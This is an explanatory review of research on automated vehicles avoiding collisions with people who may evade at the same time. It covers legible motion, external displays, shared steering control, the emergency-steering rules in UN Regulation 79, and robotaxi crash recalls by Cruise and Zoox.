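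An observer who was 90% sure that the car would go right needs much more evidence, and becomes 75% sure of the true side only after the car has moved 82 centimetres to the left. At the sideways acceleration limit of 6 metres per second squared, moving 27 centimetres takes 0.30 seconds and moving 82 takes 0.52. A maneuver to the unexpected side therefore takes about 0.2 seconds longer to read, and in that time the gap between two cars approaching each other, both at 40 mph, shrinks by 8 metres. These numbers are illustrative because the width of the bell curves is an assumption, but an unexpected maneuver takes longer to read whatever the width.

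#### Exaggerated movement

The same calculation shows why exaggeration works. An observer with no prior expectation is 75% sure of the side if the car has moved 27 centimetres by a certain moment, and 90% sure if it has moved 55. But the exaggerated movement is less predictable to a driver who already knew the side, because that driver would expect the car to move over only as far as it had to.

Dragan and Srinivasa found that a robot often has to be somewhat unpredictable to convey its intent, but that too much exaggeration confuses people and makes them less confident. The bell-curve calculation can't show this because it allows for only two goals, whereas a real driver who sees a car lurch sideways may think it is turning off the road or out of control.

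Exaggerating a swerve does little to make it easier to read in the last second. A vehicle already steering at the limit of its tyres can't move over any faster, so it can make its swerve clearer only by starting sooner.

### Signalling a side in a hallway

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) tested which goal a robot should signal to someone walking toward it. Forty-five people walked back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a wheeled robot came the other way at 0.33 metres per second. Each person did five trials, and the robot used a different strategy in each.

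The second column of the table shows how long before their closest approach the pair were already on course to pass with their centres at least 80 centimetres apart. The third column shows the robot's share of the avoiding, and the last shows people's rating of the robot's competence on a nine-point scale.

| What the robot signalled | Time on a clear course | Robot's share | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
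| The passing side that was already emerging | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| The side that the walker seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| A side chosen at random and then kept | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

Signalling the destination did not help because the two possible destinations were opposite ends of the hallway. The clearest way to signal either one was to drive straight toward it, which did not show walkers how to get past the robot. Several walkers complained that the robot ignored them or took their path.

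The random strategy is the most informative comparison. People in the hallway preferred one side, and 69% of all encounters ended on it. The share was 76% when the robot signalled nothing and only 51% with the random strategy, yet the random strategy put the pair on a clear course almost a second earlier. In the coordination game at the start, the best fixed rule is to take the side people usually take, and only information about the other party's choice can do better. The hallway result fits this, since an early, visible choice helped more than following the convention.

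But the time on a clear course reflects more than legibility. A robot that moves aside early creates space even if the walker doesn't infer its intent, and the robot did more of the avoiding whenever it signalled a side. Goyal and colleagues also asked people whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot was going, and the answers didn't differ significantly between strategies. The question itself may explain this, because everyone knew which end the robot was heading for and was unsure only about which side it would take.

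The results only partly supported the first three hypotheses. Signalling the destination worked no better than signalling nothing, so legible movement did not always beat ordinary avoidance. People walked more smoothly when the robot signalled a side than when it signalled its destination, but they rated it significantly higher only if it also adapted to them. Adapting to the walker improved the ratings, but people did not move measurably more smoothly than they did with the fixed random side.

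#### Distracted walkers

The fourth hypothesis was that clear signals would help distracted people more than attentive ones. Goyal and colleagues had another 45 people walk the hallway while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They found no evidence that distraction changed the differences between strategies on any measure, so the results did not support the hypothesis.

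The signals also worked when walkers were distracted. Distracted walkers were on a clear course 2.35 seconds before the closest approach when the robot reinforced the emerging side, compared with 0.81 seconds when it gave no signal. They also changed speed less abruptly, although they didn't rate the robot any higher. They may have picked up on its movement without thinking about it, or the robot may have just moved out of their way.

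The distraction was also fairly mild. It slowed people from 1.11 to 0.96 metres per second, but 91% of them still answered every question correctly. A walker who misread this robot could stop within a step, so the study covers routine encounters.

### Movement compared with lights and words

A robot can also announce what it will do. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of signal on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. In an online survey, 210 people each watched ten short videos of the robot turning, passing a pedestrian, starting to move or meeting someone at a crossing. After each video, they predicted what it would do next by choosing from six options.

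With no signal, people identified the vehicle's intent correctly about 14% of the time, no better than a random guess. When the vehicle moved its body, such as by leaning into a turn or crouching to give way, accuracy rose to 44%. It was 58% with lights, 82% with spoken phrases and 88% with text. Combining signals that agreed did not improve on the best single signals.

Body motion made people's guesses more accurate but slightly less confident. Confidence averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.7 when there was no signal. Under the original definition, a movement is legible only if people guess both correctly and confidently. A driver who guesses right but isn't sure may still hesitate.

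The advantage of text is probably smaller on a road. The phrases named the robot's next action, so viewers only had to read them, and the videos showed the display enlarged. Cohen and colleagues mention language differences, background noise and the observer's position as practical problems for words. They also measured how well people understood a signal after watching clips of about ten seconds, which is weak evidence of how fast they would understand it in a car. A car also can't crouch, so it can signal with its movement only by changing its speed or its position on the road.

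### Signals between oncoming drivers

Changes in speed are hard to see from straight ahead. If a car at distance *d* moves *x* metres sideways, its image shifts by an angle of about *x*/*d*. If it brakes and ends up *x* metres farther away than it would have been, its image is narrower by only about *wx*/*d*², where *w* is the car's width. The sideways shift is therefore *d*/*w* times as large, or 20 times for a car 2 metres wide and 40 metres away.

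An observer's position affects how easily they can read intent, as Wallkotter and colleagues found when people watched a simulated robot arm from different angles. Someone watching from a side street can see a car brake more easily than they can see it make a small move across the lane.

Braking in lane is hard for an oncoming driver to read. Brake lights face backward, so the driver can judge the braking only from how fast the car's image grows. But the driver has less need to read it, because a swerve to either side would avoid the car.

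#### Braking as an invitation to overtake

The overtaking experiment by Mohammad and colleagues also tested whether an oncoming vehicle could influence a driver's decision by braking. The vehicle appeared 240 or 280 metres away and would reach the participant in 6 or 10 seconds. It kept its speed in some trials, and in others it braked at 2.5 or 5 metres per second squared for two seconds, then returned to its original speed over the next two seconds.

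Mohammad and colleagues expected the braking to encourage people to overtake, but found no effect on whether people overtook or how long they took to decide. Given the reported uncertainty, the harder braking could still have had a modest effect, raising the share who overtook from 50% to about 57%.

The drivers may not have seen the braking. A vehicle that appeared 240 metres and 6 seconds away was about 200 metres away a second later. By then, even the harder braking had put it only 2.5 metres farther back than it would have been without braking, which made it look about 1% narrower. Mohammad and colleagues point out that earlier studies did find an effect when the other vehicle was only 50 or 80 metres away. They add that their simulator's screen may not have been sharp enough to show such a small change.

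#### Meeting on a narrow road

Michael Rettenmaier and Klaus Bengler of the Technical University of Munich, with several co-authors, studied drivers who met an automated vehicle on a stretch of road where double-parked cars left room for only one vehicle to pass. German law gives neither priority if both arrive together, so each has to find out whether the other will wait.

In *Communication via motion*, Rettenmaier, Dinkel and Bengler (2021) tested nine ways for an automated vehicle to move, with 34 people in a driving simulator. Drivers got through faster and crashed less often when the vehicle also moved sideways, toward the edge of the road to give way or toward the middle to go first. They also rated the vehicle's communication significantly higher when it did this.

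In *The Matter of How and When*, Rettenmaier and Bengler (2021) compared this movement with a display on the front of the vehicle. A green arrow meant that the other driver should go first, and an orange arrow meant that the vehicle would. Each of 31 drivers encountered every combination of display and movement three times. Nobody crashed when the vehicle moved sideways by a metre, with or without the display, and the few crashes all happened when it drove straight.

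The display mainly affected how quickly drivers got through. They were faster with the display alone than with the sideways movement alone, and fastest with both. Rettenmaier and Bengler explain that the arrow appears at once, while the movement takes time to build up. The vehicle moved over within 10 metres, which takes 1.2 seconds at its speed of 30 km/h.

In these encounters, the vehicle signalled just early enough for drivers to react and then brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared, a quarter of the deceleration of an emergency stop. Even so, in half of the passes drivers had already started braking before the signal, and Rettenmaier and Bengler recommend giving it earlier.

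### The dispute over external displays

The arrow is an *external display*, which uses lights, text or sound to signal to people outside a vehicle what it is doing or will do. *External human–machine interfaces* (De Winter and Dodou, 2022) reviews the arguments for and against such displays. Supporters argue they are vital because an automated vehicle has no driver to make eye contact or wave someone through.

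Simulator results give displays some support. In *After you?!*, Rettenmaier, Albers and Bengler (2020) divided 43 drivers into two groups, and the group that saw a display got through the narrow road faster and with fewer crashes. But the other group met a vehicle that gave no explicit signal. In a later experiment that also tested sideways movement, the movement was enough to prevent crashes, and the display mostly saved time. Displays therefore look useful for traffic flow, but the case for them as a safety measure is weaker.

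A display also has to reach the right person. Li, Cheng and colleagues note in *An AV-MV negotiation method based on synchronous prompt information* that displays may help when nothing blocks the view, but that a clear view is harder to count on when several vehicles meet on a narrow road. If two drivers see the same green arrow, both may think it is meant for them. An evasive maneuver often involves someone in front and someone behind, or a car and a pedestrian, and the right advice for one may be wrong for the other.

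#### When the vehicle signals one thing and does another

All three Munich experiments also included a failure. In the 2021 display experiment, the parked cars were only on the automated vehicle's side, so the law required it to wait. It showed the green arrow and moved toward the edge of the road. Then, 30 metres before the narrow stretch, it lost track of the oncoming car, switched to the orange arrow, moved back toward the middle and drove on.

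Fifteen of the 31 drivers crashed, even though all of them said they had noticed the change, and Rettenmaier and Bengler judged that they had enough time to avoid a collision. In the earlier experiments, which used only the display or only the movement, 95% and 97% of drivers crashed. Using both signals together probably helped, although the experiments tested different groups of drivers. The simulated vehicle never reacted to the driver after giving its signal, so a real one that could brake again might avoid some of these crashes.

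The failure also made drivers in the 2020 experiment take longer to get through later encounters and find the display less useful, and it made drivers in the movement experiment trust automated vehicles less. Rettenmaier and Bengler conclude that a vehicle should never change its maneuver once it has signalled one.

In an emergency, it is hard to guarantee that a vehicle will keep to one plan, because a small change in one of its estimates can switch the plan from braking to swerving. A display that showed the plan would switch too, perhaps just as the other driver had started to act on it.

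The vehicle could instead show only what it is already doing, for example with a front light that comes on when the vehicle brakes. A later change of plan would not make that signal false, but the light would give less warning than an announcement of what the vehicle plans to do.

Contradictory signals may not make people as cautious as they should be. Cohen and colleagues showed viewers videos with contradictory signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the robot's body turned left. Viewers were less confident than when the signals agreed, but no less confident than when there was no signal.

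### How much time a signal needs

A signal helps only if the driver notices it, understands it and acts on it before impact. Rettenmaier and Bengler allowed 1.34 seconds for this in their narrow-road encounters. They allotted about 0.1 seconds for seeing the signal, 0.04 for turning the eyes to it, 0.6 for deciding what to do and 0.6 for moving a foot to the pedal. A better signal shortens only the time spent deciding.

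Drivers who saw the display and the sideways movement together took 1.30 seconds on average, which is close to the prediction. But that was the third time they had seen this combination, they were already looking at the vehicle, and they knew a signal was coming. Someone who had never seen the display would probably need longer.

Drivers don't have to move a foot to steer, so they might respond to a display by steering after about 0.74 seconds. In the earlier head-on example, the automated vehicle starts to swerve 0.05 seconds after the cars come into view, and the human starts to swerve at 0.80 seconds. If a display lit up as the automated vehicle began to swerve, the human might respond to it at 0.79 seconds, which leaves practically no time to change the first move. The swerve only becomes visible at about 0.35 seconds, too late to affect that move.

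None of these experiments tested whether a signal can stop two drivers from swerving into each other. The hallway robot moved slower than walking pace, the people in the online survey were in no danger, and the overtaking drivers had at least 6 seconds and could drop back into their lane. The regular narrow-road encounters allowed gentle braking. Only the failure trials resembled an emergency, which the vehicle's misleading signal had helped create.

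Signals are more likely to work when the other driver sees the vehicle earlier. A swerve takes about 0.3 seconds to become visible, and the other driver needs another 0.8 seconds to respond and 0.8 more to move 2 metres aside. The vehicle therefore has to start swerving about 2 seconds before impact for the driver to respond in time. Drivers in head-on conflicts often wait that long to act anyway. In a study by Muttart and colleagues, drivers braked only 1.3 seconds before impact when the oncoming car had crossed the line at 3.5 seconds. If that car were automated and steered clearly to one side 3 seconds before impact, a driver could respond at 1.9 seconds, more than half a second before the drivers in the study braked.

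## What happens when the person inside the vehicle reacts too?

An automated vehicle's evasive maneuver can also conflict with the reaction of the person in its driver's seat. In the earlier head-on example, the automated vehicle moves 2.2 metres to its left. If its startled occupant grips the wheel hard enough to halve that movement, the vehicle moves only 1.1 metres and hits the oncoming car, even if the other driver goes straight.

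The person's reaction can conflict with the automated maneuver in any vehicle that still has a steering wheel and pedals. An ADS that works only on certain roads needs both, because a person drives the rest of the way. The same conflict arises in ordinary cars with automatic emergency steering and in partially automated cars that a person has to supervise. Much of the evidence comes from these two kinds of car.

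On real roads, drivers often act while the automation is still working. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems. They analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the car kept to its lane or followed another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver began before the system switched off. The median overlap was 0.08 seconds, partly because pressing the brake commonly switches the system off. The overlap could last much longer under a different rule for dividing control.

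### Ways to divide control

Under the simplest rule, the driver always overrides the automation, which disengages once the driver presses the brake or turns the wheel with more than slight force. This lets the driver stop a false maneuver, one that the system starts when there is no danger. But a force sensor can't distinguish a deliberate action from a startled one, so a driver who flinches can cancel a swerve that was about to work.

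Under *haptic shared control*, a motor and the driver's hands turn the same wheel, and the car follows their combined turning force. The driver can feel which way the automation is steering and add to that force or resist it. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites an experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact with an obstacle. They hit it 15.2% of the time with shared control and 21.2% without.

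*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compared the two rules in a simulator. While 24 drivers overtook slower traffic, the automation steered toward a motorcyclist without warning. With shared control, drivers reacted sooner and kept a longer time to collision than when a light force on the wheel switched the automation off. The researchers detected the driver's reaction differently under each rule, which may explain part of the difference in reaction time but not the difference in time to collision. Drivers complained about forces that opposed what they wanted to do and about having to readjust after abrupt takeovers.

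Designers of shared control must also decide how hard the motor should push. In *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm*, Sarabia, Marcano and colleagues (2024) had 24 people meet an oncoming motorcycle that pulled out into their lane. A driver could easily override a torque of 3 newton metres (Nm). The team judged that avoiding the crash safely took at least 6 Nm, which a driver could still override. At 12 Nm the motor overpowered the driver, but even that would not prevent every crash, because there was so little time.

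Shared control can also fail if the system sets its limits relative to a path that its own steering changes. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) describes how unsafe assistance can then shift the limits meant to restrain it. Suppose the automation may steer up to half a metre away from the car's current path. Each time it steers the wrong way, that path moves, and the half-metre limit moves with it.

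A third option is to briefly ignore the driver's input. Researchers at Universität der Bundeswehr München ask whether there is a "shock period" in which drivers are likely to react erratically and should not be able to override the vehicle. They also point out the practical problem that if the driver turns the steering wheel during that period, its position no longer matches that of the road wheels when the driver regains control.

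### Three experiments with automatic emergency steering

The German Aerospace Center tested both ways of handling the driver's steering. Hesse, Schieben and colleagues report two simulator studies and one test-track study in *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*. Each study included an obstacle that drivers could avoid only by steering, and a false maneuver with no obstacle. The team counted a false maneuver as controlled if the car moved less than 85 centimetres sideways.

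| Experiment and rule | Crashes avoided | False maneuvers controlled |
|---|---|---|
| First simulator study: strong torque, driver can resist | 12 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Test track: driver can resist | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Test track: car ignores the driver for 0.5 seconds | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Second simulator study: car ignores the driver until they steer more than 22° against it | 37 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

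Without automatic steering, all 40 drivers in the comparison groups crashed. In the first simulator study, some drivers steered against the maneuver or held the wheel so firmly that the maneuver failed. Letting drivers override the system made it safe when it steered by mistake, but also made it useless when the maneuver was needed. On the test track, drivers who could resist ended up only 9 centimetres farther to the side, on average, than drivers who had no help.

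Ignoring the driver created the opposite problem. In the second simulator study, every driver steered hard enough against the false maneuver to regain control, but only after about 0.7 seconds on average. By the time they recovered, the car had moved 1.7 to 2 metres sideways, far enough to leave its lane. Drivers reacted differently to true and false maneuvers, so their steering could help distinguish the two, but it came too late.

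Warnings did not solve this. In the first simulator study, six of the ten drivers who felt two small tugs on the wheel in the direction of the coming swerve controlled the false maneuver, compared with three of the ten who got no warning and one of the ten who heard a beep. Only the difference between the tugs and the beep was statistically significant. In the second simulator study, no driver controlled the false maneuver, with or without a warning. Hesse and colleagues conclude that nobody had yet found a design that was both effective and controllable, and they doubt that drivers can control a false swerve at all in such situations.

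#### Why an earlier maneuver is easier to control

A simplified calculation shows how timing contributes to this dilemma. To move a distance *L* sideways in *T* seconds, a car needs a constant sideways acceleration of 2*L*/*T*². If the maneuver is false and the driver steers back equally hard after *t* seconds, the car moves

2*L*(*t*/*T*)²

before it stops moving sideways. Half of this happens before the driver acts, and half while the car loses its sideways speed.

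In the first simulator study, drivers had to move 1.85 metres to clear the obstacle. If a false maneuver were designed to cover that distance in 1.4 seconds and the driver responded after 0.7 seconds, the car would go 93 centimetres off course. If the maneuver were designed to take 2.8 seconds, the error would be only 23 centimetres. Real drivers do worse because they don't steer back instantly or with exactly the right force, but a maneuver that starts early can still be gentle enough for them to correct. However, the vehicle then has to act on weaker evidence of danger, which would probably lead to more false maneuvers.

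### False maneuvers the driver cannot stop

Drivers can also fail to stop false braking, even when the car lets them override it. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) had 32 people drive a simulated car that braked hard for no reason. Pressing the accelerator would have overridden the braking, but 25 of them failed to do it. Half of the group had received an explanation like those in real car manuals.

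Pressing the accelerator is the opposite of what people usually do in an emergency. A driver who brakes instead adds to the false braking and gives the driver of the vehicle behind even less time to react. One Tesla driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described the car braking from 80 to about 40 mph on a clear day, and stopped using the system for a month.

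Steering errors are also hard to correct, and the right to override helps little when drivers can't use it in time. When the simulated car drifted into the oncoming lane in a bend, none of the 32 drivers kept it in its own lane. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel.

### How often do people interrupt a correct maneuver?

*Do you trust me* (Britten, Johns and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a real car at Virginia Tech. Thirty-six people aged 30 to 75 first spent about two hours on public roads in a car that appeared to switch between manual driving and two levels of automation. An experimenter in the back seat simulated the automation with a second set of controls. The researchers had introduced this person as a backup driver who could assist the automation or take control if necessary.

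The participants then went to a closed test track. At about 45 mph, the car in front either swerved or braked, revealing a cardboard box in the road. The test car did the opposite to avoid hitting the car in front. It braked or swerved at about 3 metres per second squared, well below the emergency limits assumed in the earlier examples.

Video was available for 34 participants. Eleven reached for the steering wheel, but only two intervened, one during braking and one during a swerve. Both switched the automation off with the brake pedal and put their hands on the wheel, and neither had a collision.

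The person who interrupted the braking steered around the box into the next lane, perhaps copying the car in front. That lane was empty, but on a busy road the same reaction could turn a safe stop into a collision. The person who interrupted the swerve pressed the brake but did not steer until the car had finished changing lanes.

These interventions came 3.0 and 2.3 seconds after the maneuver began. Both would have been too late in an emergency swerve, which can be over in about 1.3 seconds. But the person who interrupted the swerve had reached for the brake within 0.2 seconds and for the wheel within half a second. A startled driver's hands could therefore interfere with an emergency swerve before the driver has decided whether to intervene.

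Two people out of 34 is about 6%, but with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. The maneuvers were moderate, there was no oncoming traffic, and the participants had known the car for only a few hours. The backup driver may also have reassured them. Britten and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers interrupted harder braking 16 to 26% of the time, and another in which more than half intervened when the vehicle was bringing itself to a safe state. Intervention rates from moderate maneuvers on a quiet track therefore can't be applied to a head-on emergency.

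### Taking over is not the same as avoiding the crash

Designers often judge a handover by how fast the driver takes control. In *Coming Back into the Loop*, Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017) tested whether that speed predicts who crashes. At the University of Leeds, 75 people used an automated car in a simulator. Before each critical event, some saw the road normally, while others had a number task, a view obscured by simulated fog, or both fog and a quiz. The view then cleared, an alert prompted them to check the road, and three seconds later the car in front braked hard.

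People who had seen less of the road took over later. Those who had seen everything took over an average of 3.7 seconds after the view cleared, compared with 4.5 seconds for those in heavy fog with no task. But the groups did not differ significantly in when they began to avoid the collision, which was after about 5 seconds on average in every group.

Starting to avoid the collision late predicted a crash, but taking over late did not. Louw and colleagues measured urgency as the closing speed divided by the remaining gap, the inverse of the time to collision. Every driver who crashed started avoiding the car in front when this value was above about 0.3 per second, meaning a time to collision of less than about 3.3 seconds. The real time left was shorter because the car in front was still braking.

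Everyone who crashed had only braked, but some drivers who started their maneuver just as late avoided a crash by steering. All the crashes happened the first time drivers met the critical event, so experience probably helped. The advice to start early is sound, partly because a later start leaves less room for any maneuver.

The drivers who had a normal view of the road took control, on average, about 1.2 seconds before they began to avoid the collision. If taking control switches off a system that was about to act, a quick takeover could mean that neither the driver nor the system tries to avoid the crash during that time. Keeping emergency braking active until the driver brakes hard enough could reduce this risk.

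Wang and Zhou's field data show that this interval matters because the danger often continues to grow after the driver has started to respond. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The data don't show that the takeovers made things worse, because drivers tend to take over when danger is growing, and the automation might have done no better.

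### What the rules require

The rules on emergency steering favour the driver. An older version of UN Regulation 79, on EUR-Lex, lets drivers override steering assistance at any time by "deliberate action". *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) added specific requirements for an *emergency steering function*, which detects a possible collision and briefly steers to avoid it or make it less severe.

- The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kilograms.
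- The car must not leave the road, cross a lane marking or hit another road user. It may return to its own lane if it has drifted out or the driver was changing lanes.
- Where there is no lane marking, it may move no more than 75 centimetres in that direction.
- It must warn the driver with a light and with a sound or vibration, at the latest when it starts to steer.

A force of 50 newtons on a steering wheel with a 19-centimetre radius produces 9.5 Nm of torque. That is close to the 9.9 Nm maximum in the first German simulator study, where only 10 of 30 drivers controlled the false maneuver. A limit on force therefore doesn't guarantee that a surprised driver can respond in time. The limit would also rule out ignoring the driver for half a second, because no force on the wheel would override the system during that time.

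The limits on sideways movement do more to contain a false maneuver. But they would also prevent the swerves into the opposite lane that Hesse and colleagues tested, so some crashes that only a larger swerve could avoid would still happen.

Driver-assistance systems can also let the driver choose which way to steer. Euro NCAP's *TB 037* (2022), a test procedure from the European car safety programme, covers systems that support a driver who is steering around a hazard when automatic braking can't prevent the crash. Leaving the direction to the driver avoids a disagreement, but it doesn't help a driver who freezes.

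The UN has amended Regulation 79 since 2018. A 2025 EU proposal, published by the Council of the EU, refers to the regulation's fourth series of amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN adopted a fifth series in 2026, which allows countries to approve the steering of vehicles with an automated driving system, including vehicles without manual controls.

### Vehicles without controls

In a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, a startled passenger can't weaken a swerve or cancel the braking, but the manufacturer also can't rely on anyone on board to correct a false maneuver. The German results suggest that, in the last second or two, losing that correction reduces protection less than it seems to, since drivers who couldn't immediately resist the false swerves failed to control any of them.

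Removing the controls does not change how people outside react, so the conflict with them remains.

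## What happened in crashes where the vehicle misjudged the other party's next move?

On 3 June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco braked hard in the middle of a left turn to make way for an oncoming car, and the car hit it. On 8 April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas steered right because its software predicted that a car would pull out in front of it, but the car stopped and they collided. Both companies described their software's predictions in recall reports, whereas most crash reports cover only how the vehicles moved.

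Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. The companies write the accounts themselves, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* warns that the data may be incomplete or unverified.

The table sorts the main cases into mutual evasion, failed predictions and surprised followers. In a failed prediction, the vehicle acts on a wrong forecast, whether or not the other party is trying to avoid anything. A surprised follower is someone behind the vehicle who did not expect it to brake.

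| Crash | What the vehicle did | What the person did | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco, June 2022 | Braked in the middle of a left turn | Went straight on from a right-turn lane | Failed prediction, possibly mutual evasion |
| Zoox, Las Vegas, April 2025 | Slowed and steered right | Stopped to give way | Failed prediction, possibly mutual evasion |
| Waymo, San Francisco, July 2026 | Passed a slowing car | Moved back into the vehicle's lane | Failed prediction |
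| Zoox, Las Vegas, April 2024 | Braked hard for a cyclist | Accelerated, apparently to overtake | Surprised follower |
| Zoox, San Francisco, April 2024 | Braked hard for a motorcycle behind it | Rode up fast and crossed the lane | Surprised follower |
| Waymo, Las Vegas, July 2026 | Slowed for a stop sign | Steered right from behind | Follower, perhaps surprised |
| Waymo, Phoenix, July 2025 | Braked, steering left and then right | Moved toward it both times | Possible mutual evasion |

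None of these is a certain case of mutual evasion, because the reports don't give the person's reason for moving or how soon they moved after the vehicle did.

### A left turn in San Francisco

The Cruise vehicle was heading east on Geary Boulevard and began an unprotected left turn onto Spruce Street on a green light, meaning it had to cross oncoming traffic with no signal stopping that traffic. A Toyota Prius was coming the other way at about 40 mph, in a lane for buses and right turns with a 25 mph limit.

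According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the Prius would turn right into the Cruise vehicle's path and that both cars would enter Spruce Street together. Cruise's *reflexive planner*, an emergency planner, braked hard to let the Prius go first.

The Cruise car stopped before it had finished turning, with its rear still in the path of traffic going straight. The Prius went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear door, panel and wheel, according to Cruise's report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Report of a Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2022). People in both cars received medical treatment for what Cruise described as minor injuries.

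The point of contact suggests that the vehicle had nearly cleared the Prius's path. If it was turning at 15 mph and its tail had another 2 metres to clear, it would have been out of the way in about 0.3 seconds. Cruise published neither the vehicle's speed nor when it began to brake, so these numbers only illustrate how stopping partway across can be worse than carrying on.

#### Cruise's defense

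Cruise argued that it was reasonable to expect the Prius to turn right because of its lane. But the Prius's speed suggested that it might not. With the grip assumed in earlier examples, a car can't take a right turn with a radius of 10 metres at more than about 20 mph, and the Prius would have needed about 15 metres of hard braking to slow to that speed. If it got closer to the turn than that without slowing, it could no longer make the turn the software expected. Cruise acknowledged in the recall report that the software may not have predicted the driver's path correctly or reacted enough when the path changed.

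Cruise's main defense was that the vehicle had to choose between two risks and took the one less likely to end in a serious collision. Judging that choice by what the vehicle could have known at the time is fair, and Johnson and colleagues recommend doing the same for human drivers. But Cruise gave no probabilities for the two possible crashes, so nobody outside the company can compare their expected harm. Braking also replaced a possible frontal impact with a side impact, in which cars generally protect people less well.

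Cruise quoted a police report that named the other party as the "party at most fault", for using the turn lane at an unreasonable speed. The speed mattered because a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard needs about 38 metres to stop from 40 mph, but only 19 from 25 mph. But fault doesn't settle whether the vehicle could have avoided the crash, and automated vehicles will keep encountering people who speed.

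Cruise also pointed out that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 5 million. Few of those turns can have involved a speeding car in a turn lane, so the total doesn't show how often the planner handled that situation well.

#### Was the driver evading?

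The recall report doesn't establish whether the Prius driver was trying to avoid the Cruise vehicle or had always meant to go straight. Phil Koopman, an automated vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, raised both possibilities in comments quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Investigating California Crash Involving Cruise Self-Driving Taxi*. He suggested that the driver might have intended to turn right and then swerved to miss the stationary vehicle.

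Cruise's accounts differ on how the Prius left the turn lane. Cruise told the California regulator that the Prius entered the junction travelling straight from that lane, but wrote in the recall report that it suddenly moved out of the lane. The California account fits a driver who was using the bus lane to get past other traffic, whereas a sudden change of direction fits a swerve better.

If the driver did swerve, both vehicles may have been trying to avoid each other when they crashed. Steering behind the crossing vehicle, as most of the Leeds drivers did in the steep case, could have worked if the Cruise vehicle had kept going. But it braked, so its rear stayed in the space the driver needed.

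#### What Cruise changed

Cruise stopped its fleet from making unprotected left turns and reduced its operating area. It installed new software on 6 July 2022 and then gradually brought the turns back. The recall of 80 vehicles came at the end of August and required no further repair. In an earlier version of the filing, *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), Cruise also said that NHTSA had suggested informing the public through a recall notice.

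Cruise concluded that the new software would have taken a different path and avoided the collision. That is plausible if the Prius driver would have done the same thing regardless, but a driver who was reacting to the Cruise vehicle might have reacted differently to a different path.

### A car that stopped in Las Vegas

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) reproduces Zoox's account of a crash involving one of its robotaxis. The empty robotaxi was in the right-hand lane of an eastbound road when a car started to turn left in front of it, across the eastbound lanes. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed and steered right, which would have taken it behind the car.

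Instead, the car stopped abruptly to give way and stayed in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi braked hard, but its front bumper and wheel hit the car's left front corner. The crash report lists the robotaxi's speed as 11 mph, probably at or just before impact. If it had been traveling at 40 mph, slowing to 11 would have removed more than 90% of its kinetic energy. Zoox reported no injuries at first, but the other driver later claimed neck, back and wrist pain.

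This case supports braking in lane. According to Zoox, the car stopped short of the robotaxi's lane, so the robotaxi probably would have passed in front of it by slowing without steering. But if the car had pulled out as predicted, braking alone might not have prevented a crash.

#### What "inaccurately confident" means

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributed the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would enter the robotaxi's lane. The software gave too much weight to this path and too little to the chance that the car would stop. A forecaster is overconfident if events given a 95% probability fail to happen much more often than one time in 20, so a single wrong forecast doesn't prove overconfidence.

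Overconfidence in a prediction can change which maneuver looks best. Suppose steering right causes a crash of severity 10 only if the other car stops, and braking in lane causes a crash of severity 3 only if it pulls out. The chance of the other car pulling out must then be above 77% for steering to be better.

| Chance that the car pulls out | Expected harm of steering right | Expected harm of braking in lane |
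|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 | 2.85 |
| 60% | 4 | 1.8 |

In both rows the car is more likely than not to pull out, so an automated vehicle could make the same best guess in both cases but need a different maneuver in each. These numbers are invented, and Zoox published no probabilities.

Zoox found that the fault occurred only at speeds above 40 mph. It did not explain why, but one plausible reason is that a faster vehicle has to decide how to respond earlier, when the other car is farther away and its driver has had less time to show what they will do. A car needs about 25 metres of hard braking to stop from 45 mph, compared with 11 metres from 30 mph.

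#### Was the car fast or slow?

Zoox described the other car's approach in two ways. In a public statement quoted in *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025), the company said the car was "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane. In the recall report, Zoox wrote that the fault arises when a car "incrementally encroaches" from a driveway and then halts, and it singled out cars that creep forward. The descriptions may differ partly because the recall report covers a type of situation and the public statement covers this crash, but the crash is supposed to be an example of that situation.

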